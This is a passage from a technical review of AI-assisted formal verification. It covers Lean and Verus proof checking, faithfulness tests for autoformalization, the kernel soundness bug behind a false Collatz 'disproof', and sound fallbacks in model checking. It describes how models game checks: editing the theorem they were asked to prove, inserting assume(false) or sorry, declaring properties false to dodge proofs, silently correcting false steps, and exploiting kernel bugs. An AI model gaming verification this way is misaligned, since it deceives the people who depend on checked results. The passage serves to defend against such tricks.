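1. A model reads the original and writes probes, which are statements that should or should not follow from it. Many aim at a particular kind of mistake, such as a missing hypothesis.
2. A model translates the probes into Lean.
3. Lean spends up to 30 seconds on each probe, trying to prove or refute the implication between it and the translation.
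4. The system compares the results with what the original should imply and gives the translation a score.

For a translation F and a set of probes 𝒫, the fingerprint has two parts:

Φ⁺(F) = {P ∈ 𝒫 : F → P is provable}
Φ⁻(F) = {P ∈ 𝒫 : P → F is provable}

Detecting a translation that is too strong requires a probe that follows from the translation but not from the original, or one that implies the original but not the translation. Probes that follow from the original cannot detect the error, because a translation that is too strong implies them too.

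Mohammad and Sheikh prove that a translation with the right fingerprint is equivalent to the original, assuming that 𝒫 contains a statement equivalent to the original. Anyone who could guarantee that would already have a correct translation, so the theorem gives little assurance in practice.

Another of their theorems bounds the number of probes needed. If each random probe exposes the mistake with probability at least α, then k independent probes all miss it with probability at most (1 − α)ᵏ ≤ e^(−αk), so k ≥ (1/α) ln(1/δ) probes keep the chance of a miss below δ. The theorem also assumes that the prover finds every provable implication.

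These premises conflict when a translation is true but differs from the original. The extreme value theorem and its swapped version are both provable, so they are logically equivalent, and a perfect prover would give them identical fingerprints. No probe could then expose the mistake, so α would be zero. Plain equivalence has the same weakness. The method can presumably still catch such cases because the real prover stops after 30 seconds and often needs the translation to prove a probe.

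In tests, the system caught 89.6% of the altered statements in a benchmark while wrongly flagging 3% of the faithful ones. A language-model judge caught 63.3% at the same false-alarm rate. The system did worst on changes of type, like the one from ℝ to ℕ, catching 66% of them. Mohammad and Sheikh estimate α at 0.31 for these changes, for which the formula gives 99% detection with 15 probes. The system had a budget of 32 probes across all kinds of mistake. The average of 0.31 probably includes some statements that hardly any probe exposes.

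The system rated one translation faithful even though it had made a true theorem false. The original theorem was that a group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective. The translation replaced groups with monoids, which need not have inverses, and the theorem doesn't hold for monoids. For example, adding the two numbers in a pair of non-negative integers sends only (0, 0) to 0, so the kernel is trivial, but it sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 1. Mohammad and Sheikh understate the error by treating it as a difference of convention that no proof can reveal. A separate comparison of the types did flag the change.

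### Matching phrase by phrase

All the methods so far give a verdict or score for the whole statement, but a reader who wants to repair it needs to know which part is wrong. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, ask a model to link each phrase of the original to the matching piece of Lean and label each link faithful or unfaithful. A hypothesis missing from the Lean version gets a link whose Lean side is empty.

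Checking a formal statement against the original requires the surrounding text as well as the theorem. In one example, a textbook theorem is about a vector space V, and the textbook says on an earlier page that the scalars may be real or complex. The Lean version in ProofNet allowed only complex numbers. A reader can't find this mistake from the theorem's sentence alone, and experts who had curated the dataset also missed it.

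The FaithAlign benchmark has 460 statements with 4,982 links marked by experts. Of the eight models tested, GPT-6 Astra was best at finding defects, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed defects and false reports) of 47.8%. It found every defect in 34.3% of the defective statements, but in only 4.5% of those with two or more defects. A model that repairs only the defects found by this check will often leave others in place.

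Feng and colleagues also withheld the context from 146 items. For 85 of these, the right answer became "undecidable", because reasonable readings of the original led to different verdicts. The best model recognized 28.2% of the 85 as undecidable and usually gave a definite verdict on the rest.

### Feeding in false statements

Cornish and colleagues test the translator instead of a single translation. They start with 12,784 steps from human-checked mathematical solutions and have a model alter each one to make it false. The translator then converts both versions into Lean, and a prover tries to prove or refute each Lean statement.

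The translator is at fault when it turns a true step into a false statement (error induction) or a false step into a true one (silent correction). The example with 51 is a silent correction. Silent corrections matter most when someone uses Lean to check a model's reasoning, because they hide the false steps that the check should catch.

The method needs no reference translations, but it does need most of the original steps to be true and most of the altered ones to be false. Three judge models rated 97.8% of the alterations effective, and human reviewers mostly agreed. From the results, Cornish and colleagues calculate a lower bound on how often the translator is unfaithful:

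½ × (share of true steps refuted) + ½ × (share of false steps proved) + (share of all inputs with no usable output)

Suppose a translator receives 100 pairs, each with one true step and one false step. The prover refutes its translations of 4 true steps and proves its translations of 30 false ones, and the translator produces no usable output for 10 of the 200 inputs. The bound is 2% + 15% + 5% = 22%. A weak prover can only lower this number, so a high bound is good evidence against a translator, but a low one is only weak evidence in its favor. A translator that wrote `0 = 0` for every true step and `0 = 1` for every false one would get a bound of 0%.

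Of the four specialized translators tested, Goedel was the best at keeping true statements true. On the three harder datasets, it was also the most likely to make false statements provable. Its developers had trained it to produce provable statements, which probably explains both results. General-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made fewer silent corrections than any of the specialized translators.

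### Problems that ask for an answer

Many mathematical problems are questions, such as "If 3ˣ = 5, what is 3ˣ⁺²?" A Lean theorem has to be a claim, so the translator must turn the question into one. *Sage* (Hirtz, Jafarrahmani et al., 2026) compares three ways to do this. Writing the answer into the theorem requires knowing it first. Leaving a gap for the answer forces the prover to edit the statement. Claiming only that an answer exists can make the problem trivial, since `∃ y, 3^(x+2) = y` holds with `y` equal to `3^(x+2)`.

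Single-step translators often guess the answer when they have no known solution. Hirtz and colleagues found unverified answers in 70.9% of such translations, and their own system reduced this to 2.7%. A wrong guess normally produces an unprovable theorem, but the prover's failure on it looks the same as failure on a theorem that is hard but provable.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, written by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three of them within 24 hours. According to Xena, the cause was a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code, though about 45% of the 722 manuscripts did.

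Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. On November 12, Xena reported that people still had not done the necessary checks for many of the papers, though the post gives no reason to expect the checks to fail.

The first check is to compare the main theorem in the Lean code with the one in the paper. For around 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI supplied the code that went with each paper without claiming that it covered the main result, and some of the formalizations seem to have been unfinished. But a reader who knows only that a paper "comes with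 Lean code" could easily assume that Lean has checked the main result.

Even a formal proof of the right theorem doesn't confirm that the written argument is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the proof in the paper. If the Lean statement is faithful, the Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the paper has to check that step.

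A mathematician who knows Lean can usually compare a formal statement with the original easily if the definitions it uses are already in Mathlib, where experts have reviewed them. Otherwise, the mathematician has to check the new definitions too. Xena describes a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, that depends on more than 10,000 lines of code not in Mathlib.

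The classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has proved in Lean, is a larger example. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that give the theorem its meaning. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups carefully, and considers the proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable for some errors. If the code defined one of those groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, so the claim that the list is complete would be false and unprovable. But if a definition were too broad, the list would include groups that don't belong, and that claim would only become easier to prove.

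## Rechecking finished proofs with independent tools

A finished proof, such as Axiom's for the finite simple groups, supports its statement only if it is valid. Checking it with Lean's kernel is normally enough to establish that. In July 2026, however, the kernel accepted an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, and so did a second kernel that a different programmer had written in a different programming language.

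### What the kernel's acceptance certifies

When the kernel accepts a theorem, it has established this relation:

E ⊢ p : T

E is the environment, which contains every definition, theorem and axiom in the file and its imports. T is the statement and p is the proof term. The formula means that p proves T, given everything in E.

Relying on the theorem also requires that T is the intended statement, that the definitions in E mean what their names suggest, and that its axioms are acceptable. The build process, which turns source files into E, p and T, has to deliver them unaltered. Finally, ⊢ has to work, which depends on Lean's logic, the kernel's code and the software the kernel runs on. These parts form the trusted base.

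The logic is probably the safest of them. Earlier work had shown that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if standard set theory with an added axiom about very large infinite sets is consistent. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) prove the stronger result that the same formulas about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers are provable in Lean and in that set theory.

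Building a Lean proof is a security risk because Lean files contain tactics and other programs that run during the build and can do anything the user's account can do. The Lean manual therefore distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to trick the user or the system. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group.

Xena reports that Anthropic asked the blog's author to look at its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is 13 million lines long. The author ran the build in a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach, in case the code did something harmful. The computer ran out of memory, and the author declined to make any claim about the proof until Anthropic provided a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the code compiled.

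In *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny built seven tiny Lean files to show which check exposes which kind of fault. All seven compile, and five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5.

| Fault | Files | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading statement or definition | 3 | reading the statement and its definitions |
| Added axiom or missing proof | 2 | listing the axioms |
| Theorem stored without a kernel check | 1 | replaying the proof |
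| None | 1 | |

A separate kernel also accepted the three files in the first row, because their proofs are valid. Sonny made these faults on purpose, so the counts don't measure how common each one is.

### Comparing the statement with a trusted copy

A model that cannot prove a theorem may change it. The defense is to keep a copy that the model cannot edit:

```lean
-- Challenge.lean, written by the user
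theorem target (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := by sorry

-- Solution.lean, written by the model
theorem target (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b
```

If the model had proved `a + 0 = a` under the same name, the file would still compile, but the two statements would no longer match. RAINFALL similarly checks that a model has not changed the original loop.

Comparator, Lean's tool for judging untrusted proofs, compares both the text of the theorem and the declarations it uses, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Comparator*, a copy of the tool's early documentation. Comparing the text alone would miss a submission that redefines a term but leaves the theorem's wording unchanged.

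The trusted copy can itself be wrong. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) wrote a deliberately misleading version of the Goldbach conjecture, which concerns writing even numbers as sums of two primes. This version replaces an exact equality with natural-number subtraction, which stops at 0, so the primes 3 and 3 count as a solution for 20. All six kernels on Comparator's public website accepted its proof, even though 6 is the only one of the 999,998 even numbers Karazoupis checked that equals 3 plus 3.

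Problems can also be mislabeled as open. On Lean Zulip (2026), the Lean community's discussion site, a reader pointed out that an announced solution to an open problem proved only a trivial upper bound that was already in the literature. The problem collection had marked the bound as open by mistake.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a useful self-audit of the 26 Lean files that support the site's pages. The operators asked Xena's four questions about each file: whether its statements match the page's claims, whether it compiles, which axioms it uses and whether a second kernel accepts it. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the pages went beyond what the files prove, and two files no longer compiled under the newest Lean. This is a small sample from one site, but it suggests checking first whether the statements match the claims.

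### Listing the axioms

The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, including those used by earlier theorems. Three standard ones are harmless:

- **`propext`:** logically equivalent statements are equal.
- **`Quot.sound`:** when a new type groups related objects together, objects in the same group become equal, as 3 and 15 do on a 12-hour clock.
- **`Classical.choice`:** one can pick an element from any type that has one.

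If `sorryAx` is on the list, there is a gap in the proof or in a theorem it relies on. Lean can still show a check mark beside a theorem when the gap is in an earlier one. Any other name means someone has added an assumption, and the theorem is only as reliable as that assumption.

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, shows why the list is worth reading. Some proofs need a long calculation that would be slow inside the kernel. Lean can run such a calculation as compiled code and record the result as an axiom, a method known as native evaluation. Trail of Bits found a string function whose compiled version disagreed with its logical definition while trying out a code-review tool with GPT-5.6. By the definition, a certain string was empty, but the compiled code returned a non-empty one. Together, the two results give a contradiction,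 from which any theorem can be proved. The company used it to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, and Lean displayed its check marks.

The axiom list for this proof had four entries:

```text
propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound,
flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1
```

The fourth entry is an axiom that records the native calculation. Lean's kernel had worked correctly, since the theorem does follow from that axiom, but the axiom was false. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory-safety part of the problem about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch five days after the report.

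According to the Lean manual, native calculation is generally trustworthy inside vetted tactics, although the user then has to trust the compiler and parts of the standard library. Outside those tactics, the user also has to trust every library function that has a separate compiled version. Since version 4.29, Lean has created a separate axiom for each native calculation, so a reader can see which ones a proof depends on. External checkers cannot repeat these calculations because they don't have Lean's compiler.

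The difference between definitions and compiled code also matters to anyone who runs a verified program. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. A later test ran it 105 million times and found no memory errors in the application code but two bugs outside what the proofs cover, according to the result quoted in jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026). One of the bugs was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs.

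The list of axioms a proof depends on can change even if nobody edits the proof. Artificial Wasteland found a one-line theorem for which Lean 4.35.0 lists two axioms and Lean 4.36.0 lists three, because the newer version finds a different proof of a library fact. It is therefore better to check that every listed axiom is permitted than to require the list to match an earlier one.

### Trust markers in Verus

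Trust markers are tags such as `assume` and `admit`, which make Verus accept a statement without proof. A file may contain legitimate markers before the model starts work, for example on a library function whose code Verus does not analyze. A useful test compares the markers before and after the model's work and rejects any the model added.

Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026), in *TLA-Verus*, build this kind of check into a larger system. They translate designs for distributed software into Verus and have models prove properties of them. Scripts check that the model has not edited the design or inserted a statement such as `assume(false)`. The work is divided among three accounts on the computer:

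1. The prover, a language model, writes the proof and can run Verus.
2. The reviewer, a model session with no memory of the prover's work, examines each version and lists its objections.
3. The gatekeeper, a set of scripts, merges the proof only if the checks pass and the reviewer accepts it.

The prover could otherwise merge its own work and skip both tests.

The researchers use a simpler arrangement to compare models. Each task file has 755 lines of fixed definitions, then the problem, then an empty proof. The model returns only the body of the proof, and a script inserts it into the original text. This prevents the model from changing the problem, but the marker check is still necessary because the model can write `assume(false)` inside the proof.

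A prover can also avoid a hard proof by declaring the property false. Strelbytska and colleagues allow such declarations because some of the properties are false. The reviewer has to retrace the counterexample and challenge the argument. In one run, the reviewer rejected such a claim, and the prover then proved the theorem.

These precautions matter more in Verus than in Lean, because Verus relies on an SMT solver and doesn't produce a proof term that a second kernel could recheck.

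### Replaying the proof outside the build

Lean saves the results of a build in compiled files. A program that runs during the build can add a theorem to these files without sending it through the kernel, and the axiom list may not show this. `lean4checker` reads the saved declarations and rechecks them with the kernel in a new process. It also catches mistakes in how Lean keeps track of proofs that it checks in parallel. However, it relies on the saved files being correctly formatted, and it cannot help if code run during the build has already taken control of the computer.

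Comparator closes most of these gaps. On Lean Zulip (2025), Jason Rute had asked for an officially supported tool that compares theorem statements and resists known tricks. The Lean manual now recommends Comparator whenever a proof might be malicious. It works as follows:

1. The user writes the theorem in a trusted challenge file.
2. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox and exports the proof term.
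3. Outside the sandbox, it checks the exported file and replays the proof through Lean's kernel, an external checker or both.
4. It compares the proved statement with the challenge file and the axioms with a permitted list.

A kernel bug from July 2026, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, shows the value of this separation. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), a malicious program could use the bug to make the kernel accept any theorem, but only if it ran in the same process. Comparator never lets a program do this, so the bug did not affect it.

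The second kernel was optional. The sample configuration on Reservoir, Lean's package directory, permits the three standard axioms and leaves the external checker off, so Comparator still depends on one kernel being correct.

According to the manual, even with every option on, users still have to trust Lean's logic, Comparator's own code, the sandbox and the challenge file, and assume that no bug affects all the checkers at once.

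### Bug 14576 and the Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture is about a procedure that halves a number if it is even, and multiplies it by 3 and adds 1 if it is odd. Starting from 6, repeating the procedure gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1.

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the conjecture is false. The proof contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of `False`, a statement that should have no proof, and reported the bug as number 14576. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour.

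de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains what had gone wrong. Leonardo de Moura is Lean's chief architect. The fault was in the kernel's handling of nested inductive types, which are data types that refer to themselves inside another type, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. For some of these types, the kernel left out a check on part of the definition. Lean's normal front end makes that check, so an ordinary user would not have run into the bug. A program that sent the definition directly to the kernel could exploit it.

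Nanoda checked the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug, a missing check on a name in another kind of expression. Kumar's proof used both bugs by placing an invalid expression in the part that Lean's kernel skipped. Nanoda checked that expression but wrongly accepted it.

Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda's developers had fixed it a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar's repository passed the check by a week-old version of nanoda, but an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen Chen's report.

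One proof got past both kernels by exploiting a different bug in each, although no single bug affected both. The last assumption in the Lean manual therefore has to cover more than bugs the kernels share. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that the same method worked through Comparator, and advises users to update nanoda as well as Lean.

If two kernels each wrongly accept one in a thousand invalid proofs, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept about one in a million. That estimate applies to proofs that go wrong by accident. Someone who keeps searching, or a model that keeps revising until both kernels accept, needs only one invalid proof that gets past both. A second kernel makes this search harder, but by less than the estimate suggests.

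Some people suggested preventing the attack by restricting the programs that can run inside Lean files. De Moura disagrees, because an attacker could also write the compiled files directly, and the kernel has to reject a bad definition wherever it came from.

### How independent the kernels are

The bug led to a more thorough search, in which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to look for other mistakes in the kernel. Of the mistakes it found, nanoda caught all those in the first group. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists two kernel bugs, including 14576, that could affect Comparator users who did not also run an external checker.

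Later results were less favorable. The table covers bug 14576 and three more faults from the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), released on August 21.

| Fault in Lean | Did nanoda catch it? |
|---|---|
| Missing check on nested types (14576) | yes, except when an old version's own bug got in the way |
| Wrong test for whether a term is a proposition | no, it accepted the same false proof |
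| Saved comparisons that depended on the order of earlier ones | yes, in both known attacks |
| Memory fault in the runtime | the fault did not affect nanoda |

The second row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on independence, because both kernels accepted the same false proof without needing an unrelated bug. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean, a third kernel, was not affected. But lean4lean did share bug 14576, because its developer, Mario Carneiro, had ported that part of the design from the official kernel, including the omission.

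Some parts of a kernel are more independent than others. Memory faults in Lean's runtime cannot affect the results of Nanoda, which doesn't use it, but they could affect those of Lean4lean, which is written in Lean. Old versions of GMP, a library for arithmetic with very large numbers, could also give Lean wrong results, which a kernel without GMP would catch.

Lawrence Paulson, a developer of the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that second kernels are worthwhile. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he writes that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Storing complete proof terms for such checkers also takes a lot of memory. He would make the kernel smaller instead. Systems such as HOL Light start from a few basic rules and derive recursive functions and data types from them, so a mistake in those constructions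 cannot produce a false theorem. Lean builds its data types into the kernel, which is where bug 14576 was.

Paulson published this on July 30. Two days later, de Moura reported the bugs that nanoda had caught, which partly answers Paulson's claim. But people had found those bugs by searching for them, so they are not examples of an independent checker exposing a false result that somebody believed. Paulson's point about smaller kernels still holds, although it doesn't help much with existing work, because millions of lines of mathematics already depend on Lean's richer rules.

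### Whether models cheat without being asked

Models can find kernel bugs when people ask them to. Joachim Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unasked, only publicity stunts that made it look that way. He works on Lean's kernels and would probably hear of such a case early, but he did not measure how often this happens.

In another Lean Zulip (2025) discussion, before the bugs were found, Rute was especially concerned that proofs from models trained by reinforcement learning might contain subtle tricks.

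Models also depart from the task in simpler ways, such as changing the code they were supposed to annotate. Misu and colleagues and the tests of RAINFALL both found cases of this. Comparing the files catches such changes, whether or not they were accidental, and takes far less work than running several kernels. It makes sense to compare the files first, then check the axioms or trust markers, and add more kernels when a result is important or someone has a reason to cheat.

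### Kernels with a proof of their own

Proving a kernel correct can reduce the dependence on testing. The effort to prove lean4lean correct had exposed one bug by the time of *Lean4Lean* (2024), but in July 2026 the proof still did not cover inductive types. De Moura expects that finishing it would have revealed bug 14576.

Under Breitner's supervision, Claude wrote con-leche, a kernel in Lean, and proved it consistent. Claude did this by proving that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning sets can represent all the definitions and make all the theorems true. No set can make `False` true, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of it, provided the set theory is consistent and the compiled program follows its code. When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

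There is some circularity here, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. Replaying that proof with other kernels would reduce the risk.

A fault in Lean's compiler or runtime could also make con-leche give a wrong result. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a second version, con-ron, which deals with this. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and then proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. The consistency proof covers the logic that the two kernels share by design, but not their compilers and runtimes, which are different.

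Since version 4.35, Lean has included both kernels along with nanoda and lean4lean. The command `lake check` exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox with the official kernel, and `lake check --paranoid` adds the other four. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib, about 2.5 million lines, in roughly 100 seconds on eight threads.

De Moura writes that the current method for external kernels does not scale to very large proofs. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is more than five times the size of Mathlib, and the code for the general Courtade–Kumar theorem exceeds 50 million lines. Lean's developers are working on a more compact export format and on ways to recheck only what has changed.

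## What to do when a check fails or gives no answer

Some Lean proofs are too large for an external kernel to recheck. Checks on programs often end without an answer, usually because the solver runs out of time or memory. Someone then has to decide what the analysis should use in place of the unproved artifact. A conservative fallback is a replacement that can make the analysis less precise or slower but cannot cause a false pass.

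### Why extra executions are safe

Let R be the set of executions that the real program can have, and A the set that the analysis covers. The rule behind every conservative fallback has a short proof:

1. The verifier proves that property P holds for every execution in A.
2. Every execution in R is also in A, or R ⊆ A.
3. Therefore P holds for every execution in R.

A fallback must allow at least every execution that the real program has. Extra executions can only cause false alarms, but a real execution that the fallback leaves out may contain the defect. The real `get_record_count` returns a number from 0 to 10, so a stub that can return any number meets this rule. A stub that returns only 0 to 9 breaks it, even though 10 is the only value missing.

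The rule applies to claims about all executions, such as "no write leaves the buffer", but not to claims that some execution exists. For example, a coverage report may count a line as covered when only an extra execution reaches it.

P must also stay the same or become stronger. Suppose nobody knows whether a sorting function has to keep ties in their original order. The conservative choice is to prove the stricter version, because a function that keeps the order also satisfies the looser one. However, functions that reorder ties will then fail, even if the looser version is all that was required.

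| Doubtful artifact | Conservative fallback | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Loop invariant | drop it | the goal may stay unproved |
| Ranking function | drop it and leave termination open | no proof that the loop ends |
| Loop bound | a bound whose unwinding assertion passes, or a loop contract | solver time, or a search for an invariant |
| Assumption about an input | allow every value of the input's type | false alarms |
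| Stub | return any value and change anything the real function could change | false alarms |
| Proof of a theorem | treat the theorem as unproved | results that use it are unproved too |

When none of these is practical, the remaining option is to answer "unknown", which claims nothing and so cannot be a false pass.

### Loop contracts

A loop contract lets a bounded model checker use an invariant instead of a bound. Kani's *Loop Contracts* explains the method with a loop that subtracts 1 from `x` while `x` is above 1. At the start `x` can be any 64-bit number from 1 up, and the goal is that `x` ends at 1. With the invariant `x >= 1`, the tool replaces the loop with code like this, shown here in C:

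```c
assert(x >= 1);                /* entry */
x = nondet_u64();              /* start of an arbitrary pass */
__CPROVER_assume(x >= 1);      /* the invariant holds there */
if (x > 1) {
    x--;
    assert(x >= 1);            /* preservation */
    __CPROVER_assume(0);       /* this path ends */
}
assert(x == 1);                /* the goal */
```

This meets the rule. Once the first assertion and the one inside the `if` have passed, every value that `x` has in a real run satisfies the invariant, so the arbitrary value covers it. That includes the state after any number of loop iterations, so the `assume(0)` line leaves no state unchecked, even though it resembles the vacuous proofs described earlier. At exit `x` is at most 1 and at least 1, which proves the goal.

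If the solver couldn't prove the invariant, the fallback would be to drop it and let `x` have any value. Then `x` could be 0 at exit, and the last assertion would fail. That failure would be a false alarm, but a real violation of the goal would also make the assertion fail.

The replacement must also give arbitrary values to everything else that the loop changes. Kani works out a list of these locations and checks the loop's writes against it, so the proof fails if a location is missing. Kani doesn't check that the invariant has no side effects, and an invariant that changes a variable could lead to a wrong result.

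A loop contract still needs a ranking function to prove that the loop ends. Delmas and colleagues write that Kani warns when the ranking function is missing.

Function contracts can also replace a slow analysis. In the time library hifitime, 57 of 158 automatically generated harnesses exceeded a 60-second limit because Kani had to unroll the loop in the function `normalize` again for every caller. Delmas and colleagues gave `normalize` a contract, verified it once and then used the contract when checking its callers. With contracts like this, proofs of algebraic laws such as a − a = 0 took at most 1.1 seconds.

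### Stubs that change too little

A stub that returns any value is still not conservative if the real function also changes memory. The CProver manual's *Automatically Generating Properties* lists the stubs that CBMC's companion tool `goto-instrument` can generate for functions without code:

| Option | What the stub does | Meets the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| `nondet-return` (default) | returns any value, changes nothing | only if the real function changes nothing |
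| `havoc` | also changes the parameters and global variables that the user selects | only if the selection covers every change |
| `assert-false` | reports a failure whenever the program calls it | yes |
| `assume-false` | ends every execution that calls it | only if the real function never returns |

The `havoc` option leaves some data unchanged even if the user selects everything. It doesn't follow pointers inside a structure, so in a linked list it changes the contents of only the first node. It also skips arrays of unknown size.

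The manual demonstrates `assert-false` on a program that should add up ten numbers but skips the first. When the program detects the wrong total, it calls `internal_error`, a function without code. CBMC reports success with the default stub, but with `assert-false` it reports the call. It also raises a false alarm about a second call, which the program would make only if C's `rand` returned a negative number, and `rand` can't do that.

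Ending an execution early can hide any defect that would have followed. *Function Contracts for Bounded Model Checking of C Programs* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in six benchmark programs that call `abort()` when they detect an error. The verifier treated `abort()` as the end of the execution, so all six programs verified, even with their properties negated. The researchers replaced the call with a failing assertion and had to revise their conclusions about those programs.

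Some tools have a safer default. CIVL, a verification system with its own version of C, treats a function implemented outside the program as able to change the program's state in any way, unless the function's contract or another declaration limits it.

### Stubs that return a valid pointer

A common shortcut is a stub that always returns a valid pointer. Suppose `get_buffer` returns a null pointer when memory runs out, and the code under verification doesn't check for this:

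```c
uint8_t *buf = get_buffer();
buf[0] = 1;
```

With a stub that returns a valid object with arbitrary contents, the verifier reports success, but the real program can write to a null pointer. That execution is in R but not in A, so the stub breaks the rule even though it allows the object to have any contents.

CBMC's older model of `malloc`, C's standard function for reserving memory, never returned null either. CBMC's *How does malloc work?* tells users to avoid that model and turn on two options that let `malloc` return null. A newer manual page on Ubuntu Manpages lists both options among the standard checks, which users can still switch off.

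AutoSOUP uses valid pointers in its stubs because invalid ones would give the solver many more states to search. The stubs also leave memory unchanged at first, and a language model adds changes only when their absence keeps the analysis from reaching some code. Amusuo and colleagues call these initial stubs permissive, but they don't meet the rule. AutoSOUP's later comparison with the real code may not catch the problem, because it examines preconditions that the language model inferred from violations, and a stub that never returns null doesn't cause a null-pointer violation.

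### Three possible verdicts

A verifier that can return "unknown" as well as "verified" or "violated" doesn't have to report an unfinished check as one of the other two. BMC-Agent records unresolved timeouts and solver errors as inconclusive. It also records a result as inconclusive when the solver reports success without having checked any conditions, which catches one simple kind of vacuous result.

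BMC-Agent's other fallbacks are weaker. If a model proposes verifier settings that don't work, BMC-Agent returns to its defaults, which may have a shorter loop bound or fewer optional checks, so the analysis may cover less. After a solver error, BMC-Agent may replace a called function's real code with a stub based on its contract. According to Sun and colleagues, the result then carries over to the real program only if each call meets the precondition, the called function satisfies its contract, and the stub covers all of the function's effects.

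| Situation | What the system does | Meets the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| BMC-Agent's proposed settings fail | uses default settings | not by itself |
| BMC-Agent's solver reports an error | may replace real code with a contract stub | only if the contract covers the real code |
| BMC-Agent checked no conditions | reports "inconclusive" | yes |
| AutoSOUP can't afford a larger bound | reports that bound, keeps the smaller one | only if the result is "unknown" beyond the smaller bound |
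| Kani's unwinding assertion fails | reports failure, lists unresolved checks as undetermined | yes |
| LIFT finds no loop bound it can prove | gives no proof of termination | yes |

An "unknown" verdict from the verifier helps only if the next program in the chain preserves it. A build script that stops only when the verifier finds a violation treats every "unknown" as a pass. The script should require "verified" before continuing.

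### Results that carry their conditions

A verifier that can't prove a claim outright can sometimes prove it under a stated condition. Wang, Zhao and colleagues apply this to function contracts in ESBMC, a bounded model checker for C. As in the contract method described earlier, ESBMC first enforces the contract on the real function, then replaces each call with a stub that allows every result the contract permits. This meets the rule if enforcement covers every execution of the function.

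To enforce a function's contract, the verifier unrolls the function's loops to some bound b. If every unwinding assertion passes, the contract holds for any number of iterations. Otherwise, the guarantee covers only executions within b. Using the contract misses no violation that unrolling the whole program to b would find, but both methods can miss violations beyond b.

If a contract was checked only up to a loop bound, that limit has to stay attached to the contract. Suppose someone checks that `process_record` writes only inside `dst`, using a bound of five passes and no unwinding assertion. The check succeeds because the bad write happens on the eleventh pass. When a caller is then checked, a stub based on the contract replaces `process_record`. The stub has no loop, so no unwinding assertion in that run can reveal that the bound was too short. The caller's result looks complete, although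 nobody has checked passes six to eleven.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues proved the core of their argument in 237 lines of Lean. The Lean model leaves out loops, C's memory and ESBMC's own code, and they proved the step to bounded programs on paper. They tested the implementation on one correct program and five altered versions of it. Full unrolling found a violation in two of the altered versions. The contract method caught both, but two cases are little evidence that the implementation never misses a violation. The contract method also raised a false alarm after they weakened a correct postcondition.

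ESBMC also has a known gap in checking that a function changes only what its contract lists. It compares global variables before and after the call, but not memory that the function reaches through pointers, so a function could add a node to a linked list without declaring it and still pass. CBMC's method checks each write and covers such cases. If a contract doesn't list any changes, ESBMC uses a mode described as conservative, which gives arbitrary values only to simple global variables. By the rule above, this mode would not be conservative for `process_record`, which writes through a pointer.

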